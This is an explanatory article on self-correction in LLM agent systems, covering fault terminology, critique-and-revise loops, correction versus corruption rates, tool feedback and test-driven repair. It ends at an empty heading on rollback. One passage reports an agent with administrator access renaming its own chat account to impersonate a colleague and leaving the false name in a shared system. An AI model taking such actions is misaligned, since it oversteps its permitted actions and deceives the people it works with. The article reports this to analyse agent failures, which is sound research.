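# Self-correction in LLM agent systems and whether it stops design errors from spreading

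## What self-correction is and what counts as a design error

In systems built on large language models (LLMs), self-correction means that the system finds and repairs its own errors without human help. An LLM by itself takes in text, produces text and stops. Developers now use LLMs in agent systems, where one model plans, acts, looks at the result and acts again, or several models divide a job. In many of these systems, a model checks the work and sends it back for repair.

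A check of this kind helps only if it covers the part of the system that contains the mistake. Some mistakes are in the work under review, such as a wrong sum in a table. Others, called *design errors*, are in the instructions that the work follows or in the software that runs the whole process. An agent can be good at catching wrong sums and still carefully build the wrong thing because of a design error.

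### Agents, harnesses and a small example

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its context (the text it is currently given), acts through tools such as a web browser or a code runner, and receives the results. The harness is the software around the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the part that builds the context, calls the tools, tracks state, and schedules checks and recovery. The harness also contains the rule for when to stop.

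The terms "harness" and "scaffold" do not have settled meanings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published the glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) after one of the glossary's writers heard many conflicting explanations of them at a conference. The glossary uses "scaffolding" for prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for tracing faults because a bad prompt and a bad stopping rule both come from outside the model.

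A multi-agent system is a set of agents with separate roles or contexts that exchange messages or work products on one task. Often one agent is an orchestrator, which divides the task, assigns the parts and accepts or rejects the results.

Suppose a shop owner asks such a system for a program that reads a file of orders and prints the revenue for each month. The owner attaches a note from the shop's accountant saying that an order counts in the month it ships. A planner agent, which is also the orchestrator, reads the request and the note and writes a brief, which states the task for the later agents. A coder agent writes the program from the brief. A tester agent reads the brief, makes up twelve small order files, works out the right totals for each, runs the program on them and reports back. The harness carries the messages and stores the trace, which is the recorded sequence of messages,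 actions and observations in the run.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) write an agent's choice of its next action as *a*ₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | *g*, *τ*ₜ). Here *g* is the goal, *τ*ₜ is the trace up to step *t*, and π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each possible action. This means that, apart from what the model learned in training, an agent can notice only what is in the goal it received or in its own trace, so the coder in the example never sees the accountant's note.

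### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable computers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, brought together the results of a long effort to define these terms in 2004. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

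Suppose the coder writes a loop that stops one line too early, so the program never reads the last line of the file. The loop is the fault. If the file ends in a blank line, nothing goes wrong and the fault stays dormant. If it ends in a €40 order that shipped in December, the December total in the computer's memory is €40 short, and that wrong total is the error. The error is latent as long as no check flags it. When the owner receives the table with the wrong total, the system has failed.

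These labels depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues describe propagation as follows: a component that passes on incorrect output has failed, and that failure is a fault for the component that receives the output. For example, a bad brief from the planner is a failure of the planner and a fault for the coder, even if the coder does nothing wrong. Errors spread through a multi-agent system by this kind of handover.

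Wang and colleagues apply the three terms to agents. They write a task specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the outcome the task should reach, *I* is the set of conditions that must hold throughout, *A* is the set of actions the agent may take, and *B* is its budget. A run can reach *G* and still fail if the agent breaks a condition in *I* or takes an action outside *A*.

Their running example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for the remaining 81 turns. The fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. It caused two errors: a wrong name in a shared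 system and a false belief that Alex had received the question. When the run ended, the agent had not copied the repository and its account still had the wrong name.

### The four steps of a correction

Recent research divides self-correction into several abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detection, localization and correction and treats each as separately measurable. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) makes the same division. In one of its experiments, an oracle, a checker whose verdicts are always correct, takes over detection, which isolates how well the model localizes and corrects errors. Avižienis and colleagues list a matching sequence from older engineering practice: verification, diagnosis, correction, and then, as a separate step, a repeat of the verification to make sure the repair did no damage.

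| Step | What it needs as input | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The work, and something to compare it with | The tester finds wrong totals for three of its twelve files |
| Locate | A view into the work or the trace, to follow the wrong result back to its cause | Each shortfall equals the last order in the file, which points to the loop |
| Repair | The location, an idea of what right looks like, and the power to change the thing that holds the fault | The coder rewrites the loop |
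| Accept or reject | The old and new versions, and a check that also covers what worked before | The tester reruns all twelve files, including the nine that came out right |

Correcting an error requires the power to change the part of the system that contains it, which is easy to overlook. The coder may have no way to rewrite the brief, even though it can rewrite its own loop. When Wang and colleagues study failed runs, they ask whether each control that might have helped would have detected the deviation and, separately, whether it can act on the part of the system where the deviation is.

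Real corrections do not always go through onset, recognition and recovery in order. All three are visible in a trace that Duan and colleagues describe, where an agent on an airline's website clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, typed "SEA" there at step 4, recognized the problem at step 5 and got back to the airline's page at step 8. But of 725 errors that agents in their dataset repaired without outside help, 172 had no identifiable moment of recognition. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason, then pick the right product without remarking on the wasted steps. Duan and colleagues also count a recovery when the local error is gone, whether or not the task succeeds, so an agent can recover from every error it makes and still produce a wrong result.

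Accepting a repair needs care because a revision can do harm as well as good. The correction rate *c* is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, and the corruption rate *k* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a share *a* of the answers was right at first, revision changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. Take 100 answers of which 80 are right, with a correction rate of 30 percent and a corruption rate of 10 percent. Revision repairs 6 answers and spoils 8, so accuracy falls from 80 to 78 percent even though the correction rate is three times the corruption rate. The more answers are right at first, the lower the corruption rate has to be for revision to improve accuracy.

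### What a check compares the work against

Detecting an error and deciding whether to accept a repair both require something to compare the work with, called a reference. It can be a specification, a test, a source of facts, or just the model's own judgment of what looks right.

Self-correction is intrinsic when the model has only the original prompt and its own output. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes it as a model revising its answer after its own critique, with no outside label or verifier. External feedback is information that the model did not generate. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the field, lists sources that include code executors, proof assistants, search engines, known correct answers, human comments and stronger models. When the tester in the example runs the program, the totals the program produces are external feedback, but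 the totals the tester compares them with are not, because it worked those out from the brief.

Agents sometimes write the reference themselves. An Anthropic post on harness design for long-running applications describes a system of three agents, a planner, a generator and an evaluator, that builds whole applications from a prompt of a few sentences. Before each stretch of coding, the generator and the evaluator negotiated a "sprint contract" that defined what would count as done. One contract had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application and reported bugs where it didn't meet the contract. This gives the evaluator specific criteria to test against, but the test is only as good as the contract and the product specification behind it.

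The reference a system is checked against can itself be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against what the system is for, which may differ from what its specification states, so a program can fully comply with its specification and still fail its user because the specification is at fault. They also distinguish verification, which checks the system against given conditions, from validation, which checks the specification. Tester agents mostly do verification.

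Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a small real example from an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at a particular path, an agent can do everything the task asked and still fail. That failure at least gives a sign that the task and the tests disagree, whereas if both contained the same error, the agent's work could pass without revealing it.

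### Three places where a fault can sit

The loop that stops a line early is a fault in a single step of execution. The brief was fine and the harness worked. The coder could notice the fault by rereading its code, and the tester could notice it if some of its files do not end in a blank line, because both have the information they need in their context.

Now suppose the coder's loop is correct but the planner misread the accountant's note and wrote "group the orders by order date". This is a design-phase fault, meaning a fault in a brief, requirement, plan or architecture that later agents take as given. An order from 30 January that shipped on 2 February is now counted in January instead of February. The coder follows the brief and the tester takes its expected totals from it, so all twelve files pass. Only the planner has the note in its context, along with its own misreading of it. The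 coder or the tester might question the instruction, but grouping orders by order date is a normal thing to do. The accountant would see the problem at once when comparing the table with the books.

The remaining kind is a framework fault, a fault in the agent system itself, which covers its roles, prompts, message routes, stopping rules, checks and harness code. In this example, the faulty loop is back and the brief is correct, but the harness has a shortcut that its developers once added. If the tester's report contains the word "passed", the harness skips the planner's review and delivers the program. The tester writes "9 of 12 tests passed", and the owner gets a broken program. The tester reported correctly but never learns what happened to the report, and the planner never receives it. The trace does show three failed tests followed by a delivery, so a person or another agent with access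 to the trace could notice the problem if they looked. Wang and colleagues found a similar fault in real runs where a model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

The discussion so far covers which agents have the evidence. Only experiments can settle whether they act on it. The visible symptom also doesn't show where the fault is. For example, MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures, has a label for incorrect verification that would fit the tester's approval of the misdated program, even though the fault is in the brief.

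The borders between the three places are not sharp. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that an effective brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early on, the developers let the lead agent give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated work on 2025 supply chains. The vague brief was a design-phase fault, but it traces back to a framework fault, because the developers had allowed such briefs. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) classify faults differently in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to run and maintain agent systems, and count badly configured roles and prompts as part of the task specification.

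A chain of causes has no definitive starting point. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell acknowledge in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* that one can always ask why the programmer made the mistake, and they use the concept of "fault" to stop the recursion. Someone who wants to repair a system can sensibly stop at the earliest cause that a change could remove.

### Correction within a run and lasting change

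When the coder rewrites its loop, it fixes this shop's program. But correction within a run leaves the agent system unchanged, so the system may write a similar faulty loop in a later run. A lasting change alters something that later runs also use, such as a prompt, a tool description or a line of harness code.

Avižienis and colleagues draw a related distinction in dependable computing. Error handling removes the incorrect state, for instance by rolling back to a saved earlier one, while fault handling keeps the cause from acting again. An agent system that handles only errors can repeat the same failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that in 56 of 95 failed runs the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would repeat it. They based this judgement on traces that an LLM had annotated, and did not rerun the agents to test it.

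People often make the lasting changes to an agent system. The evaluator in Anthropic's application builder was at first a poor tester. It found real problems but rated them as minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, an engineer read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt. This isn't self-correction, because a human diagnosed the problem. In its research system, by contrast, Anthropic had an agent test a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time, because they avoided most of the mistakes.

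## How an agent critiques and revises its own answer

In the simplest form of self-correction, a single model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it, with no outside information. Developers can add this to almost any agent because it takes only one or two more prompts. The difficulty is that the model has to find its own mistakes.

### The generate, critique, revise loop

Madaan and colleagues gave the loop its standard form in 2023 with Self-Refine, a method that needs no extra training. It has three steps:

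1. The model receives the task and writes a first answer.
2. The same model receives the task and the answer, and writes feedback on the answer.
3. The model receives the task, the answer and the feedback, and writes a new answer.

The second and third steps repeat until the feedback finds nothing more to fix or the loop reaches a set limit.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, write round *k* of such a loop as *r*ₖ = *M*(*q*, *p*ₖ), where *M* is the model, *q* the question, *r*ₖ the response and *p*ₖ the prompt. Each new prompt is the old prompt plus the last response (*p*ₖ = *p*ₖ₋₁ ∪ *r*ₖ₋₁), so the loop adds only the model's own writing. In the shop example, no number of rounds would show the coder that the planner misread the accountant's note.

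Later methods mostly change the critique. Chain-of-Verification replaces free-form feedback with a list of questions to check, and Self-Tick has the model write a checklist of yes/no questions about the task. A shorter version drops the critique and asks the model to revisit the question and its answer.

### The early evidence against it

Self-Refine improved results by an average of 20 percent across its original tasks, but Wan, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) that it gained little on mathematical reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (ICLR 2024), Huang and colleagues found that revising answers to reasoning tasks without outside information often failed to help and sometimes lowered accuracy. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, GPT-4 got 191 right at first and 183 after one round of self-correction.

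These totals do not determine how many answers changed, but Reitich (2026) calculated the possible ranges in *Correction and Corruption*. Nine answers were wrong at first, so the revision corrected between 0 and 9 of them and spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. GPT-4 may have corrected all nine mistakes and still lost accuracy by spoiling 17 right answers.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version that used the known correct answers to decide which answers to revise. The number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. Answers that were already right were not revised, so the gain came from correcting four wrong ones. Some of the gains in earlier studies also depended on known correct answers, which an agent does not have in actual use. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* similarly concluded that no earlier work had shown prompted models correcting themselves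 in general tasks, though a few tasks were unusually well suited to self-correction.

### The two-rate model

The correction rate *c* and the corruption rate *k* also show when revision is worthwhile and where repeated revision ends up. Let *a* again be the share of answers that are right at first. After one revision, the right answers are those that were right and survived, *a*(1 − *k*), plus those that were wrong and got repaired, (1 − *a*)*c*:

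*a*′ = *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Accuracy rises only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *ak*, or equivalently if *c*/*k* > *a*/(1 − *a*). The right-hand side is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which Reitich notes climbs steeply, from 3 at 75 percent accuracy to 19 at 95 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3 percent.

If revision corrects 30 percent of a model's wrong answers (*c* = 0.3) and makes 5 percent of its right answers wrong (*k* = 0.05), a model that starts at 80 percent accuracy keeps 76 points and gains 6, rising to 82 percent. With the same rates, a model that starts at 95 percent falls to about 92 percent, because it keeps 90.25 points and gains only 1.5.

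If the rates stay fixed, repeated revision brings both models to the same level. Accuracy stops changing when *ak* = (1 − *a*)*c*, which gives

*a*\* = *c*/(*c* + *k*) = 0.3/0.35 ≈ 0.86

Each round multiplies the gap between a model's accuracy and this level by 1 − *c* − *k*, here 0.65. The first model rises from 80 percent to 82, 83.3 and 84.1 percent over three rounds, and the second falls from 95 percent to 91.8 and 89.6 percent over two. Answers keep changing even at 86 percent, because each round corrects about four in a hundred and spoils about four others.

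*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) has a curve of the same shape, Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀), where Upp is the level accuracy converges to. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng model repeated revision as a two-state Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and arrive at the same break-even condition.

Fixed rates are a strong assumption, though. The errors left after one round are the ones the model has just failed to repair, so *c* probably falls. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that, in experiments with up to five passes, the information gained dropped to almost nothing after the first revision. The fixed-rate model predicts a slower decline.

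The rates also apply to a particular set-up, not to a model in general. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the prompt also contained a helper text from another model, the first model broke 100.

### What the measured rates look like

Work from 2025 and 2026 has replaced Huang and colleagues' general verdict with one that depends on the setting. Revision without outside information still does harm in many settings but brings large gains in others, and the two rates distinguish the harmful cases from the helpful ones.

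Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested one round of revision on 29 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). The benchmarks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (telling causes from correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-benchmark pairs, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that revision improved results on every benchmark they tried when pooled over five models. The gains were largest on SAT, where revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. In SAT, the model has to find true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, and these are hard to find but easy to check. On BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, revision helped more on subtasks that LLM judges had rated as easier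 to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). It helped little or made results worse on subtasks that were neither verifiable nor heavy on reasoning, such as recommending a film.

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested models of late 2026 in *SIRIS*. In each problem, a model had to choose the best of four designs for a system that serves LLMs to users. The model could read the output and code of a simulator, but the simulator contained a planted flaw. In half of the problems the flaw changed which design looked best, and in the other half the simulator's recommendation was still right. After the model had chosen, they prompted it to review its choice and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered. Thirteen models each made 174 choices, on 58 problems repeated three times. According to totals summed from the published counts, the review corrected 179 wrong choices and made 50 right choices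 wrong. Twelve of the thirteen models ended with more right choices than before.

The table gives rates from these studies and from Wan and colleagues, who ran one step of Self-Refine on puzzles such as Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. The last column is the level *c*/(*c* + *k*). Revision helps a model that starts below this level and hurts one that starts above it.

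| Model and task | Source | Right at first | *c* | *k* | Right after | *c*/(*c* + *k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 43.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | Stav and colleagues | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 92.7% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | Stav and colleagues | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% | 34% |
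| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | Wan and colleagues | 84.7% | 33% | 45% | 52.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, design choice | Hwang and colleagues | 51.1% | 20% | 17% | 52.3% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra, design choice | Hwang and colleagues | 87.9% | 67% | 0.7% | 95.4% | 99% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model was more than three times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it started with so few right answers that it still gained 25.5 points, while the larger model lost about one. The worked example with *c* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.05 is close to what Llama-3.1-70B did on BoolQ. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, corrected 14 of 21 wrong choices and changed 1 of 153 right choices to a wrong one.

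In the SIRIS review, a model could open files that it had skipped the first time, so the review is not purely intrinsic. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the flawed part of the simulator's code in 4 percent of conversations by the end of its first turn, and in 80 percent by the end of the review. Extra reading can't explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement, because it had read that code every time before it first chose. In most of its early mistakes, it saw the flaw and rejected a recommendation that was in fact sound. The review restored 14 of these recommendations. But the review prompt also pointed the models towards the simulator's limitations. Hwang and colleagues did not compare the review with a fresh second attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

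### Gains that are not corrections

An answer can be marked wrong at first and right after revision without any change in the reasoning. Benchmarks usually extract the final answer with a program, and if the first response has the wrong format, the program can't find the answer and marks it wrong. If the second response gives the same answer in the right format, it counts as a successful correction. *The Calibration Floor* traces most of the apparent self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters to such format changes, and provisionally extends this finding to one much larger model.

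This is a reason to be cautious about some of the largest reported gains. Tie and colleagues found that Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models from 18.6 to 40.7 percent on GPQA's science questions. But GPQA in its usual form offers four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. A baseline below that suggests that something other than wrong reasoning lowered the first answers' scores. Llama-3.1-8B's 17.4 percent on grade-school maths looks suspiciously low for similar reasons.

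### Deciding which version to keep

A revision does not have to replace the original. An agent can decide beforehand whether to revise, or compare the two versions afterwards.

The wording of the revision prompt affects the outcome. Zhang gave eleven models five different instructions to reconsider the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction did the least damage, while the more forceful instructions to switch answers corrected fewer answers than they spoiled. A checking step can also be too cautious. In one of Zhang's GSM8K runs, with the model OLMo-3-7B, the checking step kept every answer it could read, and accuracy did not change.

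Zhang also trained a classifier, called a gate, to predict from the first response whether a revision would be worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising only when the gate predicted a benefit raised it to 86.0 percent. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but using the gate eliminated the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it is unclear from the records whether every gate was tested on fresh data.

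Comparing the versions afterwards takes more computation, because the agent has to produce the revision first. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a loop that estimates how severe the errors in each version are and returns to the previous version if the estimate rises. The estimate combines the agreement among five separate solutions, the model's stated confidence and a check that each step follows from the last. Removing the rollback increased the share of tasks in which a revision made the answer worse by that estimate from 8.2 to 15.6 percent. *ACE* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a simpler rule in a slide-editing agent. Returning to the earlier version whenever the critic's score fell removed every regression on the test tasks, although average quality rose only slightly.

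These rules are only as reliable as the critic's score. If the critic scores the worse version higher, a rollback will restore the error.

### Why models miss their own errors

A model may fail to correct its own answer because it doesn't know how to do better. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested this on small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model its wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that did not give the answer away. The model then retried the question with its own hint. Only wrong answers were retried, so accuracy could not fall, yet it rose by just 4.4 points on average.

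With larger models, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* separates finding an error from fixing it by telling the model which of its answers are wrong. This raised accuracy over ordinary self-reflection by 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 7.4 points (GPT-4o). Failing to find errors is therefore part of the problem, but some answers stay wrong even after the model is told they are wrong. Similarly, in SIRIS, about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the simulator's flaw still chose the wrong design.

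Other errors go uncorrected even though the model could catch them. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui compared how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the identical error when it comes from outside. The gap, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open-source models that were not trained for long reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3 percent on average. Tsui argues that these models saw few examples of self-correction in training, so they rarely produce a word like "Wait" on their own, but can correct the error once the word is there.

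*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a claim count as the model's own. A chat system marks each piece of text with a role, such as user, assistant or tool. Chen and colleagues placed a wrong claim, for example that 5 × 16 = 96, inside the model's own earlier reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In the other conditions, they added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, with or without "Wait", as the output of a calculator, or as an entry in a memory block. They kept the audit instruction the same throughout and used a digital fingerprint to confirm that the claim was also identical.

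The experiment covered 12 pairs of model and subject area, with 30 cases for each. Showing a wrong claim as outside text, rather than as part of the model's own reasoning, increased the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of the 12 pairs. In logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the wrong claim when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but flagged it 93 percent of the time when it came as a plain user message. In the other two pairs, the models already flagged 67 and 77 percent of the errors, which left less room to improve.

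The new role label is only part of the explanation. The extra copy also separates the claim from the surrounding text, and when Chen and colleagues tested this separately on one model, the boundary and the label each contributed. The best label also varied. For Llama-3.3-70B in maths, presenting the claim as a calculator's output barely helped, while putting it in the memory block raised the correction rate from zero to 87 percent.

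The relabelling made errors visible but did not raise the accuracy of the final answers. Models had often worked out the right answer without flagging that an earlier claim was wrong. This hardly matters for a single question, but it can matter in an agent system, because the wrong claim stays in the trace, where a later step or another agent may rely on it.

A practical response is to have a fresh session of the same model review the work as outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this, though it does not measure the blind spot directly. The work is no longer labeled as the model's own, but the critic still has the same knowledge as the author. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues from information theory that if the author and the critic fail for the same underlying reasons, more rounds of critique can raise confidence without adding independent evidence that the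 answer is right. This is one reason to use tests, tools and debate between different agents.

### Training models to correct themselves

If missing examples cause the blind spot, training should reduce it. The 2024 survey had already found that large-scale fine-tuning could make self-correction work where prompting had failed. SCoRe, an early method of this kind by Kumar and colleagues, used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The model made two attempts at each problem and received a bonus when the second attempt fixed the first.

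Reasoning models made this kind of training common. Developers train them to reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning often includes checks, doubts and restarts, so much of the correction happens before there is an answer to review. On the maths problems in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the two large Llama and Qwen models without such training flagged 0 and 17 percent of the errors in their own reasoning. Two smaller reasoning models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20B, flagged 53 and 77 percent.

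Reasoning models leave fewer errors for an added critique to catch, and the critique can still do harm. Tie and colleagues saw only marginal gains from correction methods on these models. Wan and colleagues found that one step of Self-Refine lowered average accuracy over five tasks from 73 to 70 percent for o3-mini and from 69 to 61 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The form of the second pass seems to matter. Wan and colleagues also tested Self-Thought, in which the model first writes down the problem's variables, constraints and type, and then solves it again from this description. This raised accuracy to 78 percent for o3-mini and 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

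An agent that checks its answer step by step can still fail to correct a misreading of the task. Wu and colleagues planted three kinds of errors in reasoning problems. Their self-correction loop, running on GPT-4, repaired 78 percent of the arithmetic errors, 65 percent of the gaps in logic and 54 percent of the false premises.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li uses a similar idea to explain an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate of three older models repaired the smallest share of its errors on harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat got 94 percent of the problems right and repaired 17 percent of its errors. GPT-3.5 got 66 percent right and repaired 27 percent of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70 percent right and repaired 29 percent. Li argues that strong models already avoid the easy mistakes, so the errors they still make are deeper. When the models classified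 their own errors, 62 percent of GPT-3.5's were in calculation, compared with 22 percent of DeepSeek-Chat's.

The evidence for the paradox is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and repaired five of them. The confidence interval for its repair rate, 6 to 35 percent, includes the rates of both other models. Li also tested revision only on wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often revision makes correct answers wrong.

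Newer results are mixed on whether stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors. In Stav and colleagues' counts for the open-ended part of BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest of the five models, repaired about 9 percent of its errors, while the others repaired between 14 and 24 percent. On the multiple-choice part, it repaired 25 percent, nearly the highest rate. The order in SIRIS is the opposite of Li's, with GPT-6 Astra both the most accurate model before the review and the one that repaired the largest share of its errors. However, it had only 21 errors, and most came from distrusting a sound recommendation, a mistake that a second look may be well suited to fix.

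## Correction with tools, tests and the environment

The loops in the previous section ran without external feedback. An agent can get such feedback by looking things up, running a program or watching what happens on a website. In the notation for the revision loop, its prompt for round *k* becomes *p*ₖ = *p*ₖ₋₁ ∪ *r*ₖ₋₁ ∪ *f*ₖ₋₁, where *f* is the external feedback. Whether this helps depends on what the feedback contains and whether the model acts on it.

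Four mechanisms use external feedback or restore an earlier state, and an agent can combine them:

| Mechanism | What goes in | What the check compares | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-based critique | An answer and a tool such as a search engine | The answer with what the tool returns | The answer |
| Retry with a written lesson | The trace of a failed attempt and a verdict on it | The attempt with the goal, or with signs of being stuck | The agent's memory for the next attempt |
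| Run and repair | A program and some tests | The program's output with the expected output | The program |
| Rollback | A saved earlier state | Nothing, so something else has to find the error | The environment and the agent's context |

### Critique with a tool

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao et al., 2023) introduced tool-based critique, using ChatGPT and other models of the time. The model answers a question and is then prompted to identify what is wrong with its answer. It writes search queries, and the harness runs them and pastes a short excerpt from the top result into the critique. If the model judges the answer correct, the loop stops. Otherwise it writes a new answer from the question, the old answer and the critique, for up to three rounds. The evidence comes from outside the model, but the model still chooses what to search for and judges whether the excerpt contradicts its answer.

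Gou and colleagues also had the model write the evidence itself instead of searching for it, to see how much the search contributed. On 500 factual questions from the AmbigNQ dataset, ChatGPT got 51.8 percent right at first, 55.2 percent after a critique with its own evidence and 62.0 percent after a critique with search results. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several pages, the figures were 32.7, 33.1 and 40.3 percent, so most of the gain on both datasets came from the search.

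The tool mattered less in maths. For GSM8K problems, the model wrote a small program for each answer and a code interpreter ran it. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5 to 78.2 percent with the interpreter's output and to 77.0 percent without it. A likely reason is that a search result can contain the right answer, while an interpreter only prints a number or an error message, and the model still has to judge whether the number makes sense.

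A model can still change right answers to wrong ones when it has outside evidence. In tests by Gou and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 69.6 percent on AmbigNQ when it revised only its wrong answers, and 62.0 percent when it could revise any answer. If it revised the wrong answers the same way in both runs, it corrected about 37 percent of them and, in the unrestricted run, spoiled about 15 percent of its right answers.

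### Retrying with a written lesson

Some tasks take dozens of actions, and one bad choice early on can ruin everything after it. For such tasks, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had the agent start over with a note about what went wrong:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the harness records the trace.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. It can be a simple rule, a set of tests or another call to a model.
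3. If the attempt failed, the model reads the trace and the verdict and writes a short lesson.
4. The harness resets the environment, and the agent tries again with its last few lessons in its context.

One of their tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that was not there. It wrote in its lesson that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. Knowing where the lamp was helped the agent succeed on its second attempt. It again took the mug first, so the order was not the real problem.

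With written lessons, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts. The evaluator was a crude rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. An agent with the same resets but no lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts, so the extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

Other tests were less convincing. On HotpotQA, the evaluator used the correct answers, as in some early self-correction studies. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent wrote no useful lessons, and Shinn and colleagues ended the test after four attempts because it showed no sign of improving.

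### Running and repairing code

Programs suit correction loops because a computer can run them immediately. The agent runs its program on test inputs and rewrites it if the output differs from the expected output. Self-Debugging, another method from 2023, worked this way, but Shinn and colleagues note that it relied on tests that came with the problems. Their own coding agent wrote up to six tests for each problem, much like the tester in the shop example.

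The quality of these tests largely determined whether the loop helped. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the loop raised GPT-4's success rate from 80 to 91 percent. On MBPP, a similar set, the rate fell from 80 to 77 percent. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to false passes, in which a faulty program passes all of the agent's own tests and the loop ends. Of the programs that passed, 1.4 percent were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3 percent on MBPP. A false failure, in which a correct program fails a test, does less damage because the agent may still realize that the test is wrong and keep the program.

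A smaller experiment measured the effects of the tests and the written lessons separately. Of 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 30 at the first attempt and 34 with both tests and lessons. It still solved 30 with tests alone, but only 26 with lessons alone, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. The differences are only four problems, but the drop to 26 resembles the harm from revision without outside information.

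### Rolling back to a checkpoint

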